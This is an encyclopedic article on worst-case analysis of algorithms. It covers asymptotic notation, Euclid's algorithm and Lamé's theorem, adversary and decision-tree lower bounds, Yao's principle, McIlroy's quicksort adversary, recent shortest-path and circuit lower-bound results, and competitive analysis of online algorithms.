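# Worst-case analysis of algorithms: its origins, methods and rationale

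## Worst-case running time and the notation for growth rates

In computer science, worst-case analysis measures an algorithm by its running time on the slowest input of each size. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as putting a list of names in alphabetical order, and the same procedure can be quick on one list and very slow on another. The time it takes on the slowest list is an upper bound for every list of that length. Theoretical computer scientists have used this as their standard measure since the 1970s, and most of what undergraduates learn about sorting, searching and networks consists of worst-case bounds. Researchers also use worst-case analysis to prove that no algorithm for a problem can beat a certain running time, and to judge algorithms that must act before they see their whole input. Its best-known weakness is that the worst input may never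 occur in practice.

### Cost, size and the worst case

Counting an algorithm's steps requires defining a step. *Complexity of Combinatorial Algorithms* (Tarjan, 1977) uses an idealised computer called the random-access machine. In one step it can move a number between memory and a register, do one arithmetic operation, or compare two numbers. Because a memory cell can hold an arbitrarily large integer, a program could pack many small numbers into one big one and process them all in a single step. To prevent this, people usually either count each operation as taking time proportional to the length of the numbers, or limit the numbers' size. For sorting, people often count only comparisons between items.

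Size needs a decision too. For a list it is normally the number of items, and for a whole number it is the number of digits, which is very different from the number's value. With both choices made, the worst-case running time of an algorithm A is

T(n) = the maximum of cost(A, x) over all inputs x of size n.

An algorithm's running time can differ between inputs of the same size, and the worst-case running time T(n) is the longest for any input of size n. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, presents this as a way to compare algorithms that are otherwise incomparable, because in almost any pair, such as two sorting algorithms, each performs better than the other on some inputs.

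Insertion sort works the way many people sort a hand of cards. It takes the items one at a time and compares each with those already in order, starting from the largest, until it finds the right place. If 1,000 items arrive in order, each item after the first needs one comparison, 999 in all. If they arrive in reverse, the second item needs one comparison, the third needs two and the last needs 999, which adds up to 499,500. No arrangement is worse, because no item can need more comparisons than there are items before it. In general, the worst-case number of comparisons for n items is T(n) = n(n − 1)/2.

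Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and then merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their front items. A merge that produces n items takes at most n − 1 comparisons, since each comparison puts one item in its place and the last item needs none. Over all the merges, this adds up to at most 8,977 comparisons for 1,000 items. Insertion sort makes fewer comparisons than merge sort on a list that is already in order, but more than 50 times as many in the worst case.

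*Average-case running time*, which is easy to confuse with worst-case running time, is the expected running time when inputs of size n come from a stated probability distribution. If every order of 1,000 distinct items is equally likely, insertion sort makes about 250,000 comparisons on average. This average depends on the distribution as well as the algorithm. On a list of the same length with only two or three items out of place, insertion sort makes a few thousand comparisons at most.

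The *expected time of a randomized algorithm* also involves probability, but the randomness comes from the algorithm's own random choices. Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, separates the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorts each group the same way. If the pivot is always the first item, a list of 1,000 items already in order again takes 499,500 comparisons. If quicksort picks its pivots at random, the expected number is about 11,000 for *every* list of 1,000 distinct items. An unlucky series of pivots can still make a run very slow, but no particular list makes this likely.

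*Amortized time* is the time per operation, averaged over a worst-case sequence of operations, and it doesn't involve probability. For example, a table might start with room for one item and double its capacity whenever it runs out of room. Adding the 1,025th item is slow because the program must first copy the other 1,024 into a larger table, but such copying is rare. Over all 1,025 additions, the program copies 2,047 items and writes 1,025 new ones, which is just under three writes per addition. The average never exceeds three, however many items are added.

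### Euclid's algorithm and Lamé's theorem

People asked worst-case questions long before computers existed. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeatedly divides the previous divisor by the remainder until nothing is left over. The last divisor is the answer. In 1844 the French mathematician Gabriel Lamé showed that the number of divisions is never more than five times the number of decimal digits in the smaller number. Long and Webb (1998), in *Analysis of the Euclidean and Related Algorithms*, say that Euclid's algorithm is arguably the first whose worst-case running time was determined precisely.

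The proof, which Cut the Knot's *Lamé's Theorem* gives in full, works backwards from the end of the calculation. Suppose the algorithm takes n divisions. The last nonzero remainder is at least 1. The number before it is a larger exact multiple of it, so it is at least 2. Every earlier number equals the next one times a quotient of at least 1, plus the one after that, so it is at least the sum of the next two. Reading backwards, the numbers are therefore at least 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, the Fibonacci numbers, where each term is the sum of the two before. The smaller starting number must be at least the nth term of this sequence.

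In this sequence, the term five places after any given term is more than ten times as large, so it has at least one more digit. The first five terms (1, 2, 3, 5, 8) have one digit, the next five (13 to 89) have two, the five after that have at least three, and so on. Therefore, if the smaller number has k digits, n cannot exceed 5k.

The worst inputs follow from the same argument. The numbers shrink most slowly when every quotient but the last is 1, which happens when the algorithm starts from two consecutive Fibonacci numbers. Dividing 144 by 89 and carrying on gives the remainders 55, 34, 21, 13, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the algorithm takes ten divisions, exactly the bound when the smaller number has two digits.

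*Variations euclidiennes* (Verdier, Bordelles and colleagues, 2008) recounts Lamé's own example, 1597 and 987. Lamé counted 14 divisions against a limit of 15. (He left out the final division, which has no remainder, and so could write "less than" five times the number of digits in the smaller number.) The arithmetic textbooks of the day gave half the smaller number as the limit, which here is 493. For a smaller number of 100 digits, Lamé's limit is 500 divisions, while the textbook limit is a number with about 100 digits.

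From four digits on, the theorem's limit of 5 divisions per digit is slightly higher than necessary. The worst four-digit case takes 19 divisions, not 20. In *Sur le nombre des divisions à effectuer pour obtenir le plus grand commun diviseur*, Dupré (1846) lowered the factor to about 4.785 and explained that mathematicians had wanted a limit that would reassure people doing the calculation by hand. According to the PrimePages entry *Lamé's theorem*, the average is about 1.94 divisions per digit, so the worst case is roughly two and a half times the average.

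The theorem bears Lamé's name partly by accident. Shallit (1994), in *Origins of the analysis of the Euclidean algorithm*, found that Antoine-André-Louis Reynaud had published a weak bound in 1811, that Émile Léger knew the basic result in 1837, and that Pierre-Joseph-Étienne Finck gave a complete and valid proof, along different lines, in 1841. Schreiber (1995), in *A Supplement to J. Shallit's Paper 'Origins of the Analysis of the Euclidean Algorithm'*, traced the worst inputs back further, to Simon Jacob, a 16th-century German reckoning master who noticed that multiples of consecutive Fibonacci numbers make the calculation longest. Verdier and colleagues attribute Lamé's fame to his position, noting that he had joined the Académie des sciences in 1843, could publish in its proceedings, and cited none of his predecessors.

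### Running time as a function of size

Lamé's limit grows in proportion to the number of digits, while the textbook limit grows exponentially, since each extra digit multiplies it by ten. The English mathematician Henry Pocklington was early to treat this kind of difference as the important one. In a 1914 paper, quoted in Shallit's *Algorithmic Number Theory Before Computers* (2001), he recommended a test for prime numbers because its labour grew roughly as (log N)³ rather than √N. Since log N is proportional to the number of digits of N, (log N)³ is polynomial in the size of the input and √N is exponential.

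In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns presented a general theory in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*. They classified problems by the function of input size that bounds the time a Turing machine needs to solve them. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an abstract computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that a sufficiently larger time limit always allows more problems to be solved. The proof constructs a problem on which every algorithm within the smaller limit gives at least one wrong answer. As Tarjan points out, it follows that some problems have exponential-time algorithms but no polynomial-time ones.

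In the same year Jack Edmonds, in a paper on pairing up the points of a network, proposed polynomial growth as the mark of a "good" algorithm. Tarjan credited him as "apparently the first to stress" the distinction between polynomial and exponential growth, which is fair, although Pocklington had drawn it earlier. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, and one that takes 2ⁿ needs more than 10³⁰. A computer twice as fast would let the second algorithm handle inputs of size only 101 in the same time. The distinction also doesn't depend on which standard machine model is used, because these models can all simulate one another with at most a polynomial loss of time.

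### O, Ω and Θ

Talk of growth rates needs a notation, and for some years computer scientists used theirs loosely. Knuth (1976), in *Big Omicron and Big Omega and Big Theta*, a letter to the newsletter *SIGACT News*, complained of authors who reject a sorting method "because its running time is O(n²)". The symbol O gives an upper bound. Merge sort's running time is O(n²) as well, in the sense that a person with ten dollars has at most a hundred, so the phrase is no reason to reject anything. What those authors needed was a symbol for "at least". Knuth proposed these definitions:

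- O(f(n)), "order at most f(n)", is the set of all functions g(n) for which there are positive constants C and n₀ such that |g(n)| ≤ C·f(n) for all n ≥ n₀.
- Ω(f(n)), "order at least f(n)", is the set of all g(n) for which there are positive constants C and n₀ such that g(n) ≥ C·f(n) for all n ≥ n₀.
- Θ(f(n)), "order exactly f(n)", is the set of all g(n) for which there are positive constants C, C′ and n₀ such that C·f(n) ≤ g(n) ≤ C′·f(n) for all n ≥ n₀.

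Insertion sort's worst case, n(n − 1)/2, is at most n²/2, and at least n²/4 for n ≥ 2. So it is Θ(n²), with C = 1/4, C′ = 1/2 and n₀ = 2. Merge sort's worst case is Θ(n log n), and no comparison sort has a worst case with a lower order of growth. People customarily write "T(n) = O(n²)", although O(n²) is a set of functions that contains T(n), and the two sides of the equation cannot be swapped. Knuth defended this notation because thousands of mathematicians were already in the habit of using it.

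The symbols O, Ω and Θ describe functions, and none of them means "worst case". An algorithm has several such functions. Insertion sort, for example, takes Θ(n) time in the best case and Θ(n²) in the worst. One can also use Ω to state a lower bound on the worst case.

The symbols came from number theory. Knuth traced O to an 1894 book by Paul Bachmann. Edmund Landau adopted it in a 1909 handbook on prime numbers and added a small o, for functions that become negligible beside f(n). G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood introduced Ω in 1914 with a weaker meaning, in which g(n) was Ω(f(n)) if |g(n)| exceeded C·f(n) for *infinitely many* n. Knuth changed this to *all large* n. He argued that the stronger condition suited every application he had seen in computer science and that few people used the old definition, since more than half of the prominent mathematicians he asked had never seen the symbol.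 Robert Tarjan and Mike Paterson had independently suggested Θ.

Not everyone accepted Knuth's change to Ω. Consider an algorithm that takes n steps when n is odd and n² steps when n is even. Its strongest simple lower bound under Knuth's definition is Ω(n), which doesn't reflect the quadratic time for even n. Under Hardy and Littlewood's definition, the running time is Ω(n²). Vitányi and Meertens, in *Big Omega Versus the Wild Functions*, used this kind of argument for returning to the older definition. They held that a lower bound on running time should express that the algorithm exceeds a given limit on arbitrarily large inputs, though not necessarily at every size. They conceded that "f is O(g)" would then no longer be equivalent to "g is Ω(f)". The two definitions agree for functions built from powers, logarithms and exponentials, so the dispute seldom affects a result. Roughgarden gives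 Knuth's version as standard in 2020.

### The dispute over constant factors

O, Ω and Θ all discard constant factors. An algorithm that takes 3n steps and one that takes 3,000n steps are both Θ(n), even though the second takes 1,000 times as many steps and can be much slower in practice.

Knuth, who did much to spread the notation, shares the complaint. Lipton (2015), in *Is It New?*, drawing on a book of interviews with Knuth by the historian Edgar Daylight, reports that Knuth thinks people often use O to hide important information. He prefers estimates of the form f(n) + O(g(n)), which give the main term explicitly and use O only for the remainder. He would rather know that quicksort makes 2n ln n − (8/3)n + O(log n) comparisons when it sorts random numbers, and have similar formulas for its exchanges and other operations, than know only that it takes O(n log n) time on average.

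In 1977 Tarjan set out the case for dropping constant factors. They depend on the exact model of computation, they are often hard to work out, and "at least for large-sized problems" differences in growth rate outweigh them. Hartmanis and Stearns had already found an extreme instance of the first point. If a Turing machine's running time grows faster than the length of its input, one can cut that time by any constant factor by using a bigger alphabet and packing several symbols into each cell of the tape, so the constant is a poor measure of the algorithm.

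The two sorting methods show how the swamping works. These are their worst-case numbers of comparisons:

| Items | Insertion sort | Merge sort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 25 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 573 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,977 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 499,999,500,000 | 18,951,425 | about 26,000 |

Suppose that merge sort, with its extra copying and bookkeeping, takes ten times as long per comparison as insertion sort. In the worst case, merge sort is still much faster for a million items, but insertion sort is faster for 100. Tarjan's qualification about large problems is therefore essential to the argument. Many sorting libraries switch to insertion sort for short stretches of a list for this reason.

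The input size at which an algorithm with a lower growth rate becomes faster depends on how far apart the two growth rates are. Lipton considers a researcher who improves a running time from order n³ log n to O(n³), and relays Knuth's remark that the new algorithm may be no faster in practice if its hidden constant is huge. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so a new algorithm whose constant is more than 20 times the old one's would be slower on every input up to that size. At n = 1,000,000, an n³ algorithm is already far too slow for ordinary hardware, so the new algorithm would be faster only on inputs too large to run.

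Tarjan's argument also doesn't help in choosing between two algorithms that grow at the same rate. Merge sort and randomized quicksort both take order n log n time, one in the worst case and the other in expectation, so only the constants can separate them, however large n is. Those constants depend on the machine, which is a problem for Knuth's side as well. Geoffrey Irving, in a comment on Lipton's post, observed that quicksort's actual speed may depend entirely on how often it has to wait for data from slow memory. Knuth's list of operations doesn't include these waits, so an exact count of the operations on it can be as misleading as leaving out the constant.

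Exact counts do have one use that doesn't depend on the machine. If an old algorithm provably takes ¼n³ log n steps, up to lower-order terms, and a new one takes O(n³), then the new one must contain a new idea, whichever runs faster. An upper bound of ¼n³ log n on the old algorithm would not be enough to show this, because the old algorithm might also run in O(n³), in which case only the analysis would have improved.

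## How adversary arguments prove that no algorithm can do better

Merge sort needs at most 8,977 comparisons to sort any list of 1,000 items. This is an upper bound, and proving it requires analyzing only merge sort. A lower bound for sorting must hold for every sorting method, including those not yet invented. An upper bound of T for a problem means that some algorithm A has cost(A, x) ≤ T for every input x. A lower bound of T means that for every algorithm A there is an input x, which may depend on A, with cost(A, x) ≥ T.

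In an adversary argument, we imagine an adversary who answers the algorithm's queries about its input. When the algorithm compares two items, the adversary decides which is larger. The adversary has no particular input in mind and can give any answer, as long as at least one input fits all the answers so far. Each time, the adversary picks the answer that helps the algorithm least.

The argument applies to real lists even though their order, unlike that of the adversary's list, is fixed before the algorithm starts. A deterministic algorithm, one that makes no random choices, picks each comparison using only the earlier answers. After the game, we can run the algorithm on any input that fits all the answers. The first comparison is the same as in the game and has the same result, so the second comparison is the same too, and so on to the end. The algorithm therefore makes as many comparisons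 on this input as it did against the adversary.

Suppose an algorithm looks for the largest of eight different numbers and stops after six comparisons. Each comparison has one loser, the smaller number, so at least two numbers have never lost. Whichever number the algorithm names, the adversary can declare another that has never lost to be the largest without contradicting any earlier answer, so the algorithm is wrong on some input. Every correct algorithm therefore needs at least seven comparisons for eight numbers, and at least n − 1 for n numbers. Going through the list and keeping the largest number so far takes exactly n − 1.

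### Finding the maximum and the minimum together

One way to find both the largest and the smallest of eight numbers is to find the largest with seven comparisons and then the smallest of the other seven with six, for a total of 13. Ira Pohl proved in 1972 that the best possible algorithm for n numbers needs ⌈3n/2⌉ − 2 comparisons in the worst case, where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up. For eight numbers, this is 10.

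Before an algorithm can safely stop, every number except the maximum must have lost at least once, and every number except the minimum must have won at least once. That makes 2(n − 1) first losses and first wins, or 14 for eight numbers. A single comparison can produce both a first win and a first loss, and the adversary tries to let this happen as rarely as possible. In this table, a "new" number is one the algorithm has not yet compared with anything.

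| Numbers compared | Adversary's answer | First wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Both new | Either | 2 |
| One new, one that has only won | The new one is smaller | 1 |
| One new, one that has only lost | The new one is larger | 1 |
| One new, one that has won and lost | Either | 1 |
| Both have only won, or both have only lost | Either | 1 |
| One has only won, the other has lost before | The one that has only won is larger | 0 |
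| One has only lost, the other has won and lost | The one that has only lost is smaller | 0 |
| Both have won and lost | Any answer that fits the earlier ones | 0 |

The adversary can always follow the table, because raising a number that has never lost a comparison, or lowering one that has never won, doesn't contradict any earlier answer.

Only a comparison between two new numbers supplies two of the required events. Eight numbers allow at most four such comparisons, which supply eight events. The remaining six events need a comparison each, so the total is at least 10. An algorithm that makes fewer comparisons between new numbers needs more in total. For n numbers, the same count gives a minimum of 2(n − 1) − ⌊n/2⌋ comparisons, which equals ⌈3n/2⌉ − 2, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down and ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up.

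The best algorithm starts with as many comparisons as it can between numbers it hasn't yet compared, so it splits the eight numbers into four pairs and compares the two in each. Then it finds the largest of the four winners with three comparisons and the smallest of the four losers with three more, for a total of 10. If n is odd, the number left over joins both groups, and the total again equals the bound.

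### Decision trees and the cost of sorting

One lower bound for sorting can be proved without such bookkeeping. *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (Stober and Weiß, 2022) describes a sorting algorithm as a decision tree. Each node records what the comparisons so far have established about the order, the two branches below it are the possible outcomes of the next comparison, and each leaf is a complete order. The worst-case number of comparisons is the length of the longest path from the root to a leaf.

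There are n! = 1 × 2 × … × n possible orders of n items, and each must have its own leaf. A tree of depth h has at most 2ʰ leaves, so h must be at least log₂ n!, rounded up. An adversary can enforce the same bound by always giving the answer that leaves more of the possible orders open, since at least half of them then remain. For 1,000 items the bound is 8,530 comparisons, and merge sort's worst case is only about 5% above it. The larger half of the factors in n! are all at least n/2, so log₂ n! is at least (n/2) log₂(n/2), and no comparison sort can have a worst case below order n log n.

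Five items have 120 possible orders, which is more than 2⁶ = 64, so sorting them takes at least seven comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort can need eight, but a method that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 needs only seven. It compares two pairs and then the larger items of the two pairs, which gives a chain a < b < d and a fourth item c with c < d. It then inserts the fifth item into the chain with two comparisons, starting with b. At most three items in the chain are now below d, so two more comparisons are enough to place c among them.

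With 12 items the tree bound is no longer exact. It gives 29 comparisons, because the 479,001,600 possible orders fit within 2²⁹ = 536,870,912 leaves, but the true number is 30. Stober and Weiß trace this result to an exhaustive computer search by Wells in 1964. The search relies on the fact that an algorithm with r comparisons left can finish only if some comparison leads to two situations that can each be finished with r − 1. If more than 2ʳ orders are still possible, it cannot finish. A tree of depth 29 would have only about 11% of its leaves to spare, so nearly every comparison would have to split the remaining orders almost in half, and the search showed that no choice of comparisons does this.

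For sorting 16 items, the tree bound is 45 comparisons, and Ford and Johnson's method takes 46. *Towards Optimal Sorting of 16 Elements* (Peczarski, 2011) did not settle which is the minimum, and Knuth conjectured that it was 45. Stober and Weiß proved that it is 46, and that the minimum is 50 for 17 items and 54 for 18. Their result completed the list of exact values up to 22 items. The tree bound is exact up to 11 items and again at 20 and 21, and it is one too low for the other sizes in that range.

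The tree bound can also be much too low. Finding the largest of eight numbers has eight possible answers, and 2³ is 8, so counting leaves gives a bound of three comparisons, while the adversary forces seven. Counting leaves includes each answer only once, but an algorithm can reach the same answer by many paths, and on each path it has to rule out every other candidate.

For tasks between these two, such as finding the seventh smallest of 16 items, researchers are still finding exact answers. Cremer (2026), in *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons*, lowered the best known upper bound for this task from 30 to 28, which matches the lower bound. Finding the eighth smallest takes 28 or 29 comparisons, and Cremer showed that counting the leaves of a decision tree cannot by itself prove that 29 are necessary. In Cremer's computer searches, proving that no algorithm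 could stay within a given number of comparisons took much more computation than finding an algorithm that did.

### Randomized algorithms and Yao's principle

An adversary can't predict the next question of an algorithm that makes random choices. Suppose a key is in one of 100 drawers. If the algorithm opens the drawers in a fixed order, the adversary puts the key in the last one, and the algorithm has to open all 100. An algorithm that opens them in random order finds the key after 50.5 drawers on average, wherever the key is.

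Andrew Yao published a method in 1977 for proving that no randomized algorithm can beat a given cost. Let R be any randomized algorithm that always gives correct answers, and let D be any probability distribution over the inputs. Then

max over inputs x of E[cost(R, x)] ≥ min over deterministic algorithms A of E[cost(A, x)] with x drawn from D.

The left side is the expected number of steps R takes on its worst input, and the right side is the average number taken by the best deterministic algorithm for D. To prove a lower bound, one picks a distribution and shows that every deterministic algorithm is slow on average over it. If the key is equally likely to be in each drawer, searching in any fixed order means opening at least 50.5 drawers on average, so no randomized algorithm can do better than opening the drawers in random order.

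R's expected cost on its worst input is at least its average cost over D. Since R could make all its coin flips before it starts, running R amounts to picking a deterministic algorithm at random. R's average cost over D is therefore an average of the deterministic algorithms' average costs over D, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

Yao's principle treats the problem as a two-player game. One player picks an algorithm to minimize the number of steps, and the other picks an input to maximize it. A randomized algorithm R is a random strategy for the first player, and an input distribution D is a random strategy for the second. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that when there are finitely many algorithms and inputs, the best R and the best D make the two sides of the inequality equal. In principle, the method can therefore always give an exact lower bound in such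 cases, although finding the right distribution may be hard.

For sorting, making every order equally likely is enough to prove a lower bound. In a tree with n! leaves, the average depth of a leaf is also at least log₂ n!. Every randomized comparison sort therefore makes at least 8,529 comparisons on average for some list of 1,000 items. Quicksort with random pivots makes about 11,000 on average, so other ways of using random choices cannot reduce the number much further.

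### McIlroy's adversary for quicksort

Douglas McIlroy wrote a program that plays the adversary against real sorting code. The C standard library's sorting function, qsort, can sort any kind of item because its user supplies the function that compares two items. In *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, McIlroy (1999) supplied a comparison function that makes up the order of the items while the sort is running.

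Quicksort is fast when the pivot is near the middle of the list, so the adversary makes the pivot one of the smallest items. McIlroy (1998) calls an item "solid" once its value is fixed. At first every item is "gas", meaning its value is still open but larger than that of any solid item. When qsort compares two gas items, the adversary gives one of them the next unused value, starting from the bottom. If one of the two was also the gas item in the previous comparison, the adversary fixes that one. The programmer's account *quicksort killer* explains that this fixes the pivot's value within two comparisons. Nearly all the other items are still gas, so they end up on the larger side. Each round of about n comparisons therefore removes only a few items, so the total is of order n².

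This adversary works against any quicksort that chooses its pivot with a limited number of comparisons and then compares the remaining items with it in a single pass. After the sort, the values the adversary assigned form an ordinary list. A deterministic qsort that sorts this list with a normal comparison function repeats the same comparisons and is just as slow, which an attacker could use to slow down a server.

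A copy of the program in the test files of OpenBSD, an operating system, gives these counts for 4,096 items:

| Sorting method | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Quicksort with random pivots | 8,388,649 |
| Bentley and McIlroy's quicksort | 1,645,585 |
| Introsort | 151,580 |
| Heapsort | 48,233 |

Introsort is a quicksort that switches to heapsort, whose worst case is of order n log n, when too many of its splits are uneven. The decision-tree lower bound for sorting 4,096 items is about 43,250 comparisons.

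Random pivots don't help because the program answers each comparison after qsort has chosen the pivot. The low expected running time of randomized quicksort applies only to lists that are fixed before the algorithm starts.

### Shortest paths without sorting

A lower bound applies only to the task and operations in its statement. A teacher can sort exam marks from 0 to 100 by counting how many students got each mark. This takes no comparisons between marks, so the n log n bound doesn't apply. A bound is also easy to apply to the wrong task, as happened with shortest paths.

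The task is to find the distance from a starting point to every other point in a network of n points and m one-way links, each with a length of zero or more. Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 algorithm repeatedly takes the nearest unprocessed point and follows the links out of it. It processes the points in order of distance, so it in effect sorts them, and its best version takes O(m + n log n) time. According to *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025), researchers generally believed that the lower bound for sorting also applied to this problem.

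But the task doesn't include putting the points in order. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) illustrates the difference with a star, a network in which every link joins the starting point to another point. Ordering the points by distance requires sorting an arbitrary list of numbers, while finding the distances requires only reading the lengths of the links.

Duan and colleagues found an algorithm that takes O(m log^(2/3) n) time, which grows more slowly than Dijkstra's when there are only a few links per point. Like Dijkstra's, it only compares and adds lengths. Dijkstra's algorithm spends much of its time keeping its frontier (the points it has reached but not yet processed) in order, and the frontier can contain a large share of the network. The new algorithm first shrinks a large frontier. It follows the links outward from all the frontier points for k steps, where k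 is about (log n)^(1/3), which settles every point whose shortest path goes fewer than k steps beyond the frontier. Any point still unsettled lies beyond a frontier point whose shortest paths lead on to at least k points. These groups don't overlap, so at most one point in k can start one. The algorithm continues from these starting points alone, and separates the nearer ones from the farther ones without sorting them completely.

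The old lower bound still holds when the order is part of the answer. Haeupler and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Optimality of Dijkstra via Beyond-Worst-Case Heaps*, proved that a version of Dijkstra's algorithm is the best possible for this task on every network, up to constant factors, if an adversary picks the lengths. For distances alone, the upper bound has continued to fall, and *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* lowered it to an expected O(m + n log log log n) for networks with two-way links. For a million points, log log log n is about 2, so this bound is very close to the time needed to read the network.

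### Lower bounds for general computation

An adversary argument depends on information about the input that the algorithm does not yet have. An ordinary computer can read all n digits of its input in n steps, after which the argument no longer applies. Proving that a problem takes n² steps, or exponentially many, requires showing that computing the answer is slow even when the whole input is available. Hartmanis and Stearns did this in 1965, but for problems they constructed for the purpose. The great open question is whether P = NP, that is, whether computers can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions they can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

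Without proofs, researchers have often relied on conjectured lower bounds, and three of the best known turned out to be false in October 2026. Gasarch (2026), in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, goes through them:

- Finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero was supposed to take about n² steps. There is now an algorithm that takes O(n^1.9992).
- Finding the distances between all pairs of points in a network was supposed to take about n³ steps. An O(n^2.9995) algorithm now exists for integer lengths.
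- The exponential time hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical conditions on n variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. The new algorithm takes 2^O(n log log n/√log n).

These algorithms have little practical use, but other researchers had derived many more lower bounds from the conjectures, and those bounds are now unsupported.

A lower bound that researchers had sought since the late 1970s was proved the following month. It concerns algebraic circuits, which start from variables and constants, can only add and multiply, and can reuse earlier results. In an n × n grid of numbers, there are n! ways to choose n entries with one from each row and each column. The permanent multiplies the entries in each choice and adds up the products, and the determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. For a grid with rows a,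 b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. Circuits can compute the determinant with polynomially many operations. Leslie Valiant conjectured that they cannot do this for the permanent, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP because VP and VNP are algebraic counterparts of P and NP.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof, found by their AI systems, of a lower bound on the number of operations needed to compute the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's bound as 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) and OpenAI's as 2^Ω((log n)^(5/4)). Any polynomial nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but they are still far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations of the best known method. The proofs exclude number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, because plus and minus are the same there and the permanent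 equals the determinant. Both proofs use diagonalization, as Hartmanis and Stearns had.

A day later OpenAI released a lower bound for multiplying two n × n matrices (grids of numbers). Gasarch reports that any circuit of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, and an algorithm from October achieves that exponent. No such bound has been proved for circuits that work on individual bits.

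Experts disagree about how close this brings a proof that P ≠ NP. The morning after the matrix result, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt a proof was "not far". Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, considers it far out of reach, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary programs. For example, trying random numbers is a quick way to test whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes anything other than zero. The corresponding question for circuits of logical ANDs and ORs, whether any input makes the output true, is as hard as any problem in NP, even when the circuit has only two layers.

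## Competitive analysis of algorithms that cannot see future requests

An *online algorithm* must answer each request before it sees the next. An operating system, for example, must decide which data to remove from memory without knowing what its programs will need later. An adversary can therefore choose each request based on the algorithm's last decision, and a faster computer would not prevent this.

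Competitive analysis compares the algorithm's cost with the *offline optimum*, the lowest cost achievable by someone who knows the whole request sequence in advance. The *competitive ratio* of an online algorithm A is the smallest factor c for which some constant b satisfies

cost(A, s) ≤ c · OPT(s) + b for every request sequence s,

where OPT(s) is the offline optimum. The constant allows for one-off costs, such as those of a bad starting position. If the optimum can never exceed a fixed amount, b has to be zero, because otherwise it could cover the whole cost by itself.

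The lecture notes *Competitive Analysis* use the example of a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10 but doesn't know how many days the skiing will last. Suppose the skier rents for nine days and buys on the tenth. If the skiing ends within nine days, the cost is the lowest possible. If it lasts longer, the skier pays 19, while buying on the first day would have cost 10. The skier therefore pays at most 1.9 times the lowest possible cost.

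No other fixed plan has a lower ratio. If the skier plans to buy on day j, the adversary ends the skiing on that day. The skier has paid j + 9, while the optimum is the smaller of j and 10. The ratio is lowest at j = 10. A skier who never buys can pay an arbitrarily large multiple of the optimum.

Picking the buying day at random lowers the expected ratio to about 1.54 for a price of 10, and to at most e/(e − 1), about 1.58, for any price. *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems* gives the same limit for a program waiting for a resource. The program can keep checking, which uses processor time, or spend a fixed amount of it switching to other work.

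### Paging and the raw worst case

A computer has a small fast memory with room for k pages (blocks of data of a fixed size) and a large slow one. If a program requests a page that is not in the fast memory, a *page fault* occurs. The computer must fetch the page and, if the fast memory is full, remove another. The only decision is which page to remove, and the goal is to minimize the number of faults.

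If a program uses k + 1 pages, at least one is always missing from the fast memory. An adversary can therefore make any deterministic rule fault on every request by always requesting a missing page. All deterministic rules thus have the same worst-case number of faults, so this measure cannot distinguish good rules from bad ones.

Someone who knew the sequence could do much better with László Bélády's 1966 rule, which removes the page whose next request is farthest in the future and always gives the fewest possible faults. With k + 1 pages, the program must request all the others before it requests the removed one again, so the faults are at least k requests apart. Roughgarden points out that the adversary's sequence gives the online rule a fault rate of 100%, while the optimal rule's is at most 1/k.

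### Move-to-front and the inversion argument

Sleator and Tarjan (1985), in *Amortized Efficiency Of List Update and Paging Rules*, made this comparison with the optimum for paging and for unsorted lists. To find an item in an unsorted list, a program searches from the front, so finding the item in position i costs i. The program may then move that item forward for free. It may also swap any two neighboring items at any time, at a cost of 1. Three simple rules for rearranging the list were already in use:

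- Move-to-front moves the item just found to the front.
- Transpose swaps it with the item directly ahead of it.
- Frequency count keeps the items in order of their number of past requests.

Transpose looked better than move-to-front in average-case analysis. If each request is an independent random draw with fixed probabilities, the long-run average search time of move-to-front is at most twice that of the best fixed order. Ronald Rivest proved that, under the same assumption, transpose does at least as well as move-to-front, and strictly better unless there are only two items or all items are equally likely. But when Jon Bentley and Catherine McGeoch tested the rules on real data, transpose did worse than frequency count, and move-to-front did about as well as frequency count and sometimes better. Real requests often come in bursts for the same few items, which the assumption of independent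 draws ignores.

Sleator and Tarjan proved that move-to-front costs at most twice as much as any other algorithm A on every request sequence, even if A is given the whole sequence in advance. The proof assumes that both algorithms start with the same list. An *inversion* is a pair of items that appear in opposite orders in the two algorithms' lists. The number of inversions is the *potential function*, a measure of how much the current state could add to later costs. The amortized cost of a request is its actual cost plus the change in the potential. The potential starts at zero and is never negative, so the total actual cost is at most the total amortized cost.

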